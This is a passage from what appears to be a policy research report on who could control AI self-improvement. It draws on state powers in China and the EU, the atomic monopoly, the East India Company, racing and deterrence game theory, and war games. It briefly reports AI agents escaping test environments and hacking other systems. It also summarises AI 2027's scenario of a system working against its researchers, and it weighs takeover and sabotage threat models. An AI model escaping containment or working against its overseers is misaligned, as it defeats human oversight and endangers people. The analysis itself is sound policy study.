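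The Chinese state can also hold shares that give it far more control than their financial value would suggest. In January 2023 a state-backed fund acquired 1% of an Alibaba subsidiary. Such "golden shares" can come with a board seat and a say over certain decisions, which is much more control than a stake of the same size would give at Anthropic. Officials have also shown that they can discipline the largest companies. In November 2020 they stopped the stock-market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, days before it was due, after its founder Jack Ma had criticised regulators. The following year they fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan for abusing its market power. Neither company could count on a court to delay the government for months, as one did for Anthropic.

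Government direction doesn't always produce the result officials want. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei chips, but that technical problems led the company to return to Nvidia's. The government has also let China's many developers compete and publish their models' weights, which makes it less likely in the short run that a single Chinese actor will gain control. It could quickly reverse this policy, though, because pooling the country's chips under one project would face fewer legal obstacles than in the United States.

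On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. By contrast, the US order in June treated remote use as an export. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source releases would get simpler licensing. *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, 2026) adds that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

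The draft would leave most Chinese AI freely exportable, according to the ministry. It matters because it would let Beijing decide case by case which models leave the country. If Chinese laboratories came close to automating their research, Beijing could withhold the weights that trailing developers abroad now download. Washington and Beijing could then both keep a leading laboratory's methods at home, and countries without a frontier laboratory would lose access to methods from both.

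### Authority without a leading laboratory

Unlike a private laboratory, the European Union has detailed legal powers over frontier AI but no frontier developer. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's revenue rate of $65 billion a year, 3% is almost $2 billion.

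These powers have a clearer legal basis than Lutnick's letter. The AI Act sets out what providers must do, and companies can challenge the Commission's decisions in court. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems.

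The Commission's power depends on laboratories wanting access to European customers. A laboratory that kept its strongest model for its own research would have less to lose, and some lawyers argue that the act's research exemption already covers testing inside laboratories. The Commission also can't seize model weights from a data centre in Tennessee. Fines and bans could slow a company that depends on European revenue, but they couldn't give Europe control of a self-improvement loop.

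Europe, in turn, depends on the United States for access to American models. In June, a decision made in Washington led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers, including those in Europe. Although the European Commission can keep a model out of Europe, only the United States could make Anthropic turn one back on.

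## Historical cases: the atomic monopoly and the chartered companies

The government actions of 2026 took place while several laboratories were competing, whereas older cases show what an organisation did with an asset its rivals lacked. From July 1945 to August 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs, but it did not disarm the Soviet Union or stop it from building a bomb. The English East India Company, a private business, came to rule much of India, and Parliament took 85 years to bring it under control and replace it.

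### Assembling the Manhattan Project

American work on the bomb began in universities. In 1942 Vannevar Bush, who headed wartime research, arranged for the Army to take over construction, partly for secrecy and partly because its engineers knew how to build large plants. The Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010), an official history, describes how General Leslie Groves then recruited private firms, including the chemical company DuPont. DuPont's managers doubted that anyone could mass-produce plutonium by 1945, and they were wary because critics had accused the company of profiteering in the First World War. Groves appealed to their patriotism. DuPont agreed to work for its costs plus one dollar, offered the government all its patents, and promised to leave the bomb business after the war.

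Other firms built and ran the uranium plants. Scientists kept working on the project but lost influence, and some at the University of Chicago complained that their laboratory was turning into a subsidiary of DuPont. The state was clearly in charge of this early lab-state complex. It gained control through contracts, money and wartime loyalty, and did not have to seize a company that already had the bomb.

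The Manhattan Project cost about $2.2 billion and employed some 130,000 people at its peak. The National Park Service's *Science & Engineering of the Manhattan Project* puts the total number of people who worked on it at well over 600,000. Copper was so scarce that the Army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury for the project's magnets. By the end of the war, the site at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, was using a seventh of the electricity generated in the country.

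### State ownership by law

After the war, Congress had to decide who would own the new technology. Many of the project's scientists opposed a first bill that would have kept the military in control and threatened people who broke its security rules with ten years in prison. President Harry Truman withdrew support for it and in August 1946 signed a rival bill by Senator Brien McMahon. The U.S. Congress, in the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, set up a commission of five civilians and gave the state control of almost everything needed for a bomb:

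- **Materials and plants.** The commission owned all plutonium and enriched uranium in the country, and every plant that could make enough for a bomb in a reasonable time. Previous owners received compensation.
- **Information.** "Restricted data" covered everything about making atomic weapons or their materials, whoever had discovered it, unless the commission cleared it for publication. Courts could impose the death penalty on someone who passed it on to harm the United States, if the jury recommended it.
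- **Inventions.** Nobody could patent an invention that was useful only for bombs or their materials, and inventors had to report such discoveries to the commission.
- **Foreign exchange.** Until Congress was satisfied with international safeguards, the commission could not exchange information with other countries even about industrial uses.

None of the powers that the US government used on laboratories in 2026 comes close to this. But the act also divided power within the state. The Senate had to confirm the commissioners, and the president had to approve bomb production at least once a year. *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, from The President and the Bomb, explains that under Truman the commission kept almost all the bombs itself, for fear that the military might use them too soon. But from the Eisenhower administration onward, the military gained custody of nearly every weapon.

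Secrecy made it hard for anyone outside a small circle to check how officials used these powers. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) quotes a 1949 speech in which McMahon complained that only the commissioners, senior officers and "a few others" knew whether the country had five bombs or five hundred.

### A monopoly with very few bombs

The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* gives official totals for each year. Gartner's table *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, in a standard statistical reference work, gives higher figures.

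| Year | Official total | Gartner's total | Explosive power of the official stockpile, in thousands of tons of TNT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 | 40 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 | 180 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 | 260 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 | 1,250 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 | 4,190 |

In both series the United States had few bombs when its monopoly was most secure, and by the time it had more than a hundred and fifty, the monopoly was over or nearly over. Even the people planning for war often didn't know how few bombs there were. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes a plan from January 1946 that assumed 196 bombs when the country had about seven. Truman was visibly shocked to learn the true number in 1947.

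### Why the United States didn't use its monopoly

Generals Henry Arnold, Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay were among those who wanted to act before the Soviet Union had a bomb. So was the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who called for the United States to threaten war.

An American attack on the Soviet Union might well have failed. The United States had few bombs, had trouble assembling and delivering them, and had little idea where the Soviet atomic plants were. The Soviet army could have responded by overrunning much of Europe, and the United States had sent most of its soldiers home. Politicians also knew that the public was tired of war. The military historian Gentile adds that striking first went against a strong American ideal, so leaders who favoured a preventive war were often cryptic about it.

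Officials also thought they had plenty of time. One war plan assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956, and many policymakers opposed even a programme to detect Soviet tests. Public support for preventive war grew noticeably only after 1950, by which time the Soviet Union already had the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe think a strike could have become a realistic option if policymakers had been more alarmed and had known more about the Soviet programme.

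The bomb was also disappointing as a bargaining tool. Secretary of State James Byrnes first took a hard line with the Soviet Union, then turned to cooperation after finding that the bomb wasn't helping in negotiations. The bomb may still have made Soviet leaders more careful. When they blockaded West Berlin in 1948, they cut the roads and railways but did not shoot down the aircraft that supplied the city.

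This is evidence that a large technical lead does not automatically become power over others. However, some of the obstacles might be smaller for a leader in AI. It could use better intelligence analysis to find a rival's data centres and judge how close the rival was to catching up. A cyberattack on those data centres would also be easier to justify to the public than an atomic attack that killed millions.

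### How the monopoly ended

According to the Department of Energy, Bush and the chemist James Conant warned in September 1944 that rivals would need at most three or four years to catch up. Industrialists who met government advisers in June 1945 encouraged an estimate of three to ten years. Groves expected a longer lead because he believed the Soviet Union lacked both the industry and the high-grade uranium. The first Soviet test came four years and six weeks after the first American one and surprised most American intelligence and military planners.

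Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, was one of several spies who helped the Soviet bomb project by passing information to Soviet intelligence. This is why Joseph Stalin reacted so calmly when Truman mentioned a powerful new weapon in July 1945. Stalin later decided to copy the American bomb-making process.

The United States also gave useful information away. Days after the bombing of Hiroshima, it published the Smyth Report, an official account of the project. Groves approved the publication, wrongly thinking the report would be of little use to the Soviet Union. The Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies in translation. Groves ordered a reference to a problem in the plutonium reactors removed from the second edition, but Soviet readers compared the two editions and found it.

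David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) cites estimates that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without this intelligence. By those estimates, espionage shortened the monopoly by two or three years. Spying couldn't provide the uranium or the factories. In 1946 Soviet engineers were still struggling to build their first experimental reactor, and one historian estimates that their programme cost more than the American one.

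### The failure of the Baruch Plan

American officials considered giving up the atomic monopoly. In March 1946 a committee led by Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, with the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer as its leading adviser, proposed an international authority to own the world's uranium and run all dangerous plants. The authority would have spread these plants among several countries, so that no country would be left with all of them if the arrangement collapsed. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the proposal relied more on openness and cooperation than on immediate punishment.

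The financier Bernard Baruch, whom Truman chose to present the proposal to the United Nations, made it much tougher by demanding swift punishment for violators and no Security Council veto on atomic matters. The process would begin with a survey of Soviet resources, and the United States would give up its bombs only at the end. The Soviet Union countered by proposing a treaty under which countries would destroy all their atomic weapons within three months. In December ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan failed without Soviet agreement.

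Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the Baruch Plan would probably have failed even with better policymaking. The country that made the first concession would lose something it couldn't get back. Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace pointed out that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining cards, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium supplies, and that Baruch was asking to see both immediately. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have shown the US Air Force what to bomb. Stalin was fully committed to building a bomb, and many American officials didn't want to give theirs up.

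An AI leader that offered to share its self-improvement loop would face the same problem of who moves first. Verification could be harder too, since inspectors would have to check software as well as buildings.

### A company with an army

In the atomic case, a state controlled the technology from the start. The East India Company, by contrast, was a private organisation that acquired the powers of a state. Elizabeth I chartered it on 31 December 1600 and gave it a monopoly on English trade east of the Cape of Good Hope. In 1661 Charles II allowed it to build forts, hold trials, and make war and peace with non-Christian rulers.

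The historian Philip Stern, in *The Company-State* (2011), argues that the East India Company had been a kind of government since the seventeenth century, long before it conquered Bengal. Andrew Phillips and J. C. Sharman, in *Outsourcing Empire* (2020), explain that European rulers created such company-states because they wanted trade and influence on other continents but lacked the money and reach to pursue them directly.

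These legal powers didn't make the company strong. It went to war with the Mughal Empire in 1686, lost, and had to pay a fine and ask the emperor's pardon. It gained large territory only when that empire was breaking up. At the Battle of Plassey in 1757, Robert Clive led about 3,000 men against a Bengali army of perhaps 50,000. He won mainly because one of the enemy commanders, Mir Jafar, had secretly agreed to hold back his troops. The company then made Mir Jafar ruler of Bengal, and in 1765 the Mughal emperor gave it the right to collect the region's taxes.

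The East India Company used taxes to pay soldiers, who conquered more land, which brought in more taxes. William Dalrymple, in *The Anarchy* (2019), puts the company's army at about 200,000 men by 1803, roughly twice the size of the British army.

### How Parliament took control

The East India Company ran out of money after a severe famine in Bengal and years of military spending, and in 1772 its directors asked the government for help. This gave Parliament an opportunity to intervene. It lent the company £1.4 million and began to regulate it.

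| Year | What Parliament changed |
|---|---|
| 1773 | Created a governor-general, a council and a supreme court in Bengal, and made the directors show ministers their correspondence on government and revenue |
| 1784 | Set up a government board to supervise the company's political, military and tax decisions |
| 1813 | Ended its monopoly on trade with India, except in tea |
| 1833 | Ended its remaining trade, leaving it to govern India for the Crown |
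| 1858 | Transferred its territories, army and administration to the Crown |

The company had powerful friends, and many members of Parliament owned its shares. In 1783 the House of Commons passed a bill to put it under commissioners chosen by Parliament. George III let it be known that he would consider any lord who voted for the bill his enemy, the Lords rejected it, and the government fell. Distance also protected the company's officials in India. A letter from London could take six months to reach them, and by then they might already have fought and won a war that the directors had forbidden.

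The company kept growing under state supervision. It conquered most of its territory after 1784, when ministers could already overrule its directors. The company and the state ruled together for more than seventy years, in an arrangement much like a lab-state complex. The state took over completely after much of the company's Bengal army rebelled in 1857 and British troops helped put down the rebellion.

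### Comparison with a self-improvement loop

| | Atomic bomb | East India Company | Strong self-improvement loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did it improve itself? | No, people designed better bombs | Partly, because conquest paid for more conquest | Yes, by definition |
| Could others copy it? | The design, yes, but they still needed uranium and huge plants | Rivals could copy its army but not its tax income | The weights are easy to copy, but running many copies takes compute |
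| Could outsiders see it? | They could detect tests, but not count the bombs | Its wars were public, but news took months | They can see data centres, but not progress inside them |
| How many people did it need? | About 130,000 at the peak | A few hundred British officials in Bengal, and a large, mostly Indian army | Possibly very few |

The atomic lead didn't widen on its own, because a bomb can't design a better bomb. An AI lead might widen on its own, but if progress ran ten times as fast, a monopoly that would have lasted four years would end in about five months, leaving little time to build weapons.

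The East India Company's feedback resembles the reinvestment route in Sytsma's model, where income buys the means to earn more income. Its Indian rivals, Mysore and the Marathas, hired European officers and adopted European artillery and drill, but the company had defeated both by 1818. Their better military methods did not offset the company's larger income and better access to credit. This suggests that in AI, copying the leader's methods may not be enough for a follower that can't match the leader's compute.

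The company also needed its soldiers to obey, and in 1857 a large part of its army mutinied. The soldiers' ability to refuse orders was a check on the company's power that obedient AI systems would remove.

### What two chosen cases can prove

People often pick historical cases because the cases resemble the outcome they already expect. Zaidi and Dafoe call the atomic episode a single observation, whose outcome one large shock could have changed. They therefore give more weight to mechanisms, such as how officials reacted to poor information, than to the outcome.

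The East India Company is a particularly selective example, because most company-states did much worse. The Dutch West India Company went bankrupt in 1674, and England's Royal African Company lost its monopoly in 1698. Someone who started with those two would conclude that companies with the powers of a state usually fail. The atomic monopoly is also a selective example, because not every military monopoly ends within a few years. The Byzantine Empire kept secret for centuries the recipe for Greek fire, a liquid that burned on water.

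The Manhattan Project kept its purpose from the public while employing 130,000 people, many of whom didn't know what they were making until they heard the news from Hiroshima. A large staff therefore protects less against secret plans for AI than the earlier calculation with 200 employees suggested, at least in wartime and when each person sees only a small part of the work.

The atomic case is too reassuring in some respects. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can reliably retaliate, whereas AI has no obvious point at which more of it stops being useful. But the case is also too alarming in other respects, since states controlled atomic technology from the beginning, while private companies in many countries already develop and use AI.

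Britain could abolish the East India Company's rule because it had a far stronger navy and the company depended on its military help. A government facing a laboratory with a strong self-improvement loop would have a similar advantage only if it acted while the laboratory still needed its protection, electricity or courts.

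## Game theory and war games: how rivals respond to a leader

Other states and laboratories would also have to act early if they wanted to stop a leader. They could try to overtake it, agree with it to hold back, or sabotage its data centres. Nobody has yet faced a rival with a strong self-improvement loop, so researchers study these choices with simple mathematical games and with exercises in which people play governments and companies.

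### Racing at the expense of safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and *m*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions take time, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

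A team scores 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works. Enmity, *e*, ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Skill mostly decides the race when *m* is large, but a weak team can win by cutting corners when *m* is small.

Each team lowers its safety level until the added risk of a further cut would outweigh its benefit. The table shows the chance of disaster at that point, with *m* = 2 and *e* = 1.

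| Teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams make the race more dangerous because each team has less to lose by being careless. Each of two equal teams has a 50% chance of winning without cutting precautions, so carelessness could easily spoil its own victory. With five equal teams, that chance falls to 20%, but each team still gains just as much speed by cutting the same precautions.

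Making all capabilities public makes things worse because teams can see when a race is close. The strongest team then takes only as many precautions as its lead allows, and its safety level is its lead in capability divided by *e*. With a lead of 0.2 and an *e* of 1, the chance of disaster is 80%. With a lead of 1 or more at the same *e*, the team can take full precautions.

Adding teams can lower the risk. When each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more (*m* = 10), going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 1.3% to 0.5%, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team rarely beats four others. Lower enmity reduces the risk in every case. If *e* falls to 0.5 in the five-team row of the table, the risk drops from 60% to 20% when teams don't know any capabilities, including their own, and from 67% to 45% when they know every team's capability.

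Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, which amounts to an argument for concentrating control. But their model does not include people outside the race, so a winner that used its AI to rule everyone else would count as a success. Teams in the model also cannot sabotage rivals or make agreements with them.

### Deciding whether to start the loop

Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, asked under what conditions two parties would choose to start recursive self-improvement. Starting brings a benefit of 1 to the party that starts and an expected damage *d* to both. (Conitzer calls the damage *r*, but the growth models use *r* for something else.) The table shows one party's payoff.

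| | Both start | It starts alone | Only the other starts | Neither starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each loop adds its own damage | 1 − 2*d* | 1 − *d* | −*d* | 0 |
| A second loop adds no damage | 1 − *d* | 1 − *d* | −*d* | 0 |

In the first row, starting changes a party's own payoff by 1 − *d*, whatever the other does. The result depends on the size of *d*:

- At ¼, both start and each ends up with ½, which is better than if neither had started.
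- At ¾, both still start, but each ends up with −½ when both could have had 0. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and it occurs whenever *d* is between ½ and 1.
- At 1½, neither starts, because a party's own loop hurts it more than it helps.

The second row describes a danger that is either present or absent, regardless of how many loops are running. At a *d* of 1½, a party that expects the other to start loses ½ by joining in and 1½ by holding back, so it joins. If it expects the other to hold back, it does best by holding back too. It is therefore stable for both to start or for both to hold back. Conitzer compares this to two tenants who like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. If one is going to light candles anyway, the other may as well enjoy some too, although each would refuse to light any if living alone.

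Conitzer thinks this is close to the argument people sometimes give for starting, that someone else will do it anyway. In such a game, trust can prevent the bad outcome. A party does better to hold back if the probability that the other will too is above 1/*d*. That is 67% at a *d* of 1½ but only 10% at a *d* of 10, so two parties that both believe the loop is very dangerous need little trust. Fear of a sole controller raises the necessary confidence, from 67% to 80% if being the only one without the technology lowers a party's payoff by a further 1.

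A single optimist can upset this, because a party that puts *d* at ¼ will start whatever the other does. A party that puts *d* at 1½ then does best by joining, even though it expects to lose. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the bleaker conclusion that the players race however large the catastrophe is. If the damage falls on everyone no matter who causes it, a party that expects its rival to go ahead can't avoid the damage by waiting.

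*Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that supporters of racing see a Prisoner's Dilemma, but argues that they overestimate the prize and overlook that racing makes opponents more likely to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. These disagreements are largely about payoffs that nobody has measured. Conitzer doubts that anyone understands the risks well enough to quantify them.

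RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* adds sabotage to the options open to the United States and China. Cooperation produces the most economic growth in this game, but both countries end up sabotaging each other. Adding powerful new weapons, pre-emptive strikes or repeated rounds makes the rivalry worse. The effect of repeated rounds is surprising, since players who expect to meet again often find it easier to cooperate.

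### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argued that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. They called the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) later defended it against critics.

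The argument starts from the fear that a state with the only superintelligence could build weapons that overcome even nuclear deterrence. Its rivals could not rely on a promise never to use them. But they could damage the project, because frontier AI needs huge data centres that are hard to hide, laboratories have weak security, and the supply of advanced chips is easy to disrupt. Rivals would begin with covert interference and move on to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and finally wider hostilities. A state that expected this response would not try for sole control.

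MAIM relies on stopping a project before it succeeds, rather than on retaliating after an attack, as nuclear deterrence does. A saboteur therefore doesn't need weapons that would survive a first strike, and the threat can work even if nobody can tell who carried out the sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. The main trigger for sabotage would be what they call an intelligence recursion, meaning fully autonomous AI research, which is the strong form of the self-improvement loop.

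### Seeing the bid and agreeing on what counts

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that rivals would see a bid for control of AI self-improvement in time. He argues that spies can count chips and data centres, but a new algorithm may matter more. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025 for this reason. Research is also spread over many sites, and a state might publish false information to appear further behind than it is. Spying on a rival's progress is hard to distinguish from stealing its methods.

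Missing a rival's bid for superintelligence could be disastrous, and so could a false alarm. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, the United States might mistake this for such a bid and attack. False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose there is a 5% chance in a given year that a rival has started a strong self-improvement loop. Intelligence services detect a real loop 90% of the time and raise a false alarm 10% of the time when there is no loop. About two out of three alarms would then be false.

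Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They also say that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. That may still be too little time, since METR needed eleven weeks inside Anthropic to make a rough estimate of the company's acceleration, and a foreign intelligence service would have to work from outside.

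Inspections would help, and MAIM's supporters say the threat of sabotage gives states the leverage to demand them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) calls this circular, because without inspections a state can't credibly threaten to punish what it can't see. In the race model, inspections that reveal a close contest may also lead both sides to cut their precautions. They would therefore need an agreement to hold back, in addition to inspections.

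States would also have to know what they were deterring. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, contrast an unmistakable nuclear launch with AI research that a country automates gradually. MIRI adds that a laboratory can move closer to automated research without aiming for it, because a better general programming model will also be better at building AI.

Even people who share the same worries disagree about what counts as recursive self-improvement. In October 2026 Conitzer joined a working group at an AI safety event to list the conditions under which starting it would make sense. The members filled a spreadsheet with conditions ranging from better cybersecurity to ensuring that AI would not send probes across the universe. They also found that they meant different things by the term. It wasn't clear whether a process counted if people still supplied the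 hardware or approved each step.

A number doesn't settle the matter either, since Anthropic and METR disagreed about whether the company might already have passed its own numerical threshold.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested this by shutting down the US power grid. But an attacker knows that blacking out a country is a hostile act, whereas a company automates research for ordinary commercial reasons, so its government might not realise it had provoked a rival. Regular talks between governments, which Hendrycks and Khoja also propose, would reduce that danger more than ambiguity would.

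### Stopping a project without starting a war

MIRI expects sabotage to delay a project but not to stop it. Developers watch a training run closely and can return to an earlier saved version if someone corrupts it. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. AI chips are in many places and belong to different organisations, so operators could switch off some of them before an attack spread.

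Delaying the leader might be enough for a rival that only wants to avoid falling behind. Suppose that research speed is proportional to the number of chips and that replacing a large data centre takes two years. Losing half its research chips would then delay a leader by about a year. Most 2026 estimates put the best Chinese models four to nine months behind the frontier, so a delay that long would exceed the current gap. An attack that destroyed only 11% of the chips would delay the leader by less than three months. Sabotage could therefore remove a lead only if it did far more damage than Stuxnet and the leader didn't damage the attacker's data centres in return.

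The threat of sabotage still might not deter anyone. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a state that gives up its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so it may as well continue and hope to avoid sabotage. This is less convincing if the state has to give up only automated research, because it could then keep its data centres and the income from them, which an attack might destroy. Hendrycks and Khoja add that protecting data centres against attack takes money away from research. A state that kept going after several warnings would also reveal its intentions.

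Escalation is a more serious problem for threats to attack data centres. Wildeford and Delaney point out that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war, in which case their threat would not be credible. Most governments regard training an AI model as normal business and a missile strike on a data centre as an act of war. Hendrycks and Khoja expect these norms to change once officials understand the stakes. Building data centres far from cities would reduce deaths from a strike.

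The United States did not attack the Soviet nuclear programme while it had an atomic monopoly, which is weak evidence that states would not rush into preventive attacks. But there the leader would have been attacking the follower. Under MAIM, the follower attacks the leader because it fears losing its independence, which is a stronger motive than the United States had.

Some researchers at RAND prefer to reduce what a rival could gain from an attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the American AI industry more resilient, and *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) proposes mutual restraint and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. This approach conflicts with MAIM, whose supporters warn against protecting AI projects so heavily that rivals see it as a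 step towards war. Protecting a data centre from attack also makes it easier for its owner to attempt a takeover.

Like nuclear deterrence, MAIM offers no protection against a president or chief executive who uses AI to take power at home, and such a takeover might never cross the line at which a foreign rival would respond. Fear of sabotage would also give a government good reason to station soldiers around a laboratory and intelligence officers inside it, which is one way a lab-state complex could form.

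### How people play the race

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about a race to advanced AI. Four teams typically play governments, such as those of China and the United States, and major technology companies. Its developers drew their conclusions from 43 games over four years. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that a race usually developed between the companies, which stressed safety to governments but often neglected it internally. Governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying its AI. Disrupting the chip supply slowed AI development without stopping it and made the situation less stable.

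These results support the claim that a state might attack rather than lose. But the designers set up the game as a race between at least four powerful players, so it's not surprising that the players raced. The designers also wanted to make people more aware of catastrophic risks from AI, and the published lessons rely on what the facilitators noticed. The number of games that ended in an attack is therefore not an estimate of how likely an attack is.

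*Refining MAIM* reports a similar pattern from tabletop games, including some based on the scenario *AI 2027*. The United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects covertly. Both countries continued, but more slowly, and the paper's author had not seen a game in which spying, cyberattacks or even military strikes halted AI development. The sample is small and informal, and whoever runs a game decides how much damage an attack does.

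RAND's exercises are shorter and have a narrower purpose. Rich Girven counted 52 runs of nine different crises in about a year, with policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders as players. Each session lasted two hours and had about 13 players, for a total of more than 1,400 player hours. The number of runs has since reached the hundreds, according to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*.

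The Two Moonshots exercise is the most relevant to concentrated control. Players advise the US president after learning that China has begun a $200 billion programme to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) within 12 months. AGI is AI that can match people at most mental work. Then a leading American company announces that it has reached what it regards as AGI and asks for government support.

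*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a game. Players often recommended investment and looser energy rules, and some considered giving laboratories access to classified data. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted aggressive action, even if it meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Those who worried more about the technology itself were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China.

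The players disagreed much as the parties do in Conitzer's game, where a party's best choice depends on how much it fears the technology and how much it fears being left behind. Their disagreement also suggests that a government might strengthen a laboratory before anyone has checked the laboratory's claims. Players repeatedly wanted a better way to judge whether AGI had arrived and whether being first would matter.

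Everyone in the exercise played an American adviser, so no Chinese team could reply, negotiate or turn out to be bluffing. The scenario also had the company ask for help, so players didn't have to deal with a laboratory that resisted the government. The exercise is therefore better evidence of how American officials might reason than of how a crisis would end.

### Laboratory and state in AI 2027

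*AI 2027* is a detailed fictional forecast that Kokotajlo, Lifland and three co-authors published in April 2025, after about 25 tabletop exercises. In its scenario, a leading American company, OpenBrain, automates its research. China brings its AI companies together under state direction and steals the weights of one of OpenBrain's models. The US government responds by tightening security at OpenBrain and adding military and intelligence staff. It considers nationalising the company but leaves it in private hands.

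Later, researchers find signs that OpenBrain's newest system is working against them, and someone leaks this to the press. Officials join the company's executives on an oversight committee, and the story then splits into two versions. In one, the committee votes six to four to continue, and AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, it votes six to four to slow down, and the president uses the Defense Production Act to transfer most of the other leading American companies' compute to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world's AI compute from 20% to 50%. The committee ends up controlling superintelligence.

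The safer ending is thus also the one with a sole controller. The slower laboratory needs the extra compute to stay ahead of China, and its remaining American competitors disappear as a result. Each step has an ordinary justification, such as protecting the weights or allowing more time for safety work, and nobody needs to plan a coup. But ten people end up with more power than any government has ever had, and the vote would have been a tie if one person had voted differently.

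The scenario's authors chose these events and also designed the exercises behind the story, so the exercises aren't independent evidence for it. Events in 2026 also differed from the scenario, as the US government gained influence over Anthropic while several laboratories continued to compete. The scenario is most useful as an example of how security, safety and competition with China could all push a government towards the same merger.

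### States without a leading laboratory

Most countries can neither win the race nor credibly threaten to sabotage the leader, and several have tried to organise instead. On 21 September 2026 the President of the Republic of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), an appeal from 22 leaders representing 20 countries and the European Commission, including the leaders of Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore. Another country had joined by the next day, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026).

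The appeal came out of direct contact between heads of government. Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson (2026) report in *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* that Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, texted Canada's Mark Carney, who agreed within ten minutes. The leaders involved considered the United States reluctant to deal with the risks. Carney has proposed a global "technology stability" body to help set norms and limits.

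The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They ask governments to share reports of serious incidents and to make sure every region has access to expertise. They want UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

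Such an institution could address two weaknesses of MAIM by giving states a common trigger and a better view of one another's projects. In Conitzer's second game, verification would also make each side more confident that the other was holding back. But neither the United States nor China signed the original statement, and the appeal contains no penalty for a country that refuses inspection. Testing before deployment would also miss a self-improvement loop that a laboratory runs on models it never releases. In *Statement*, written on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risks, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the leaders' call but said the urgency of the situation required practical solutions.

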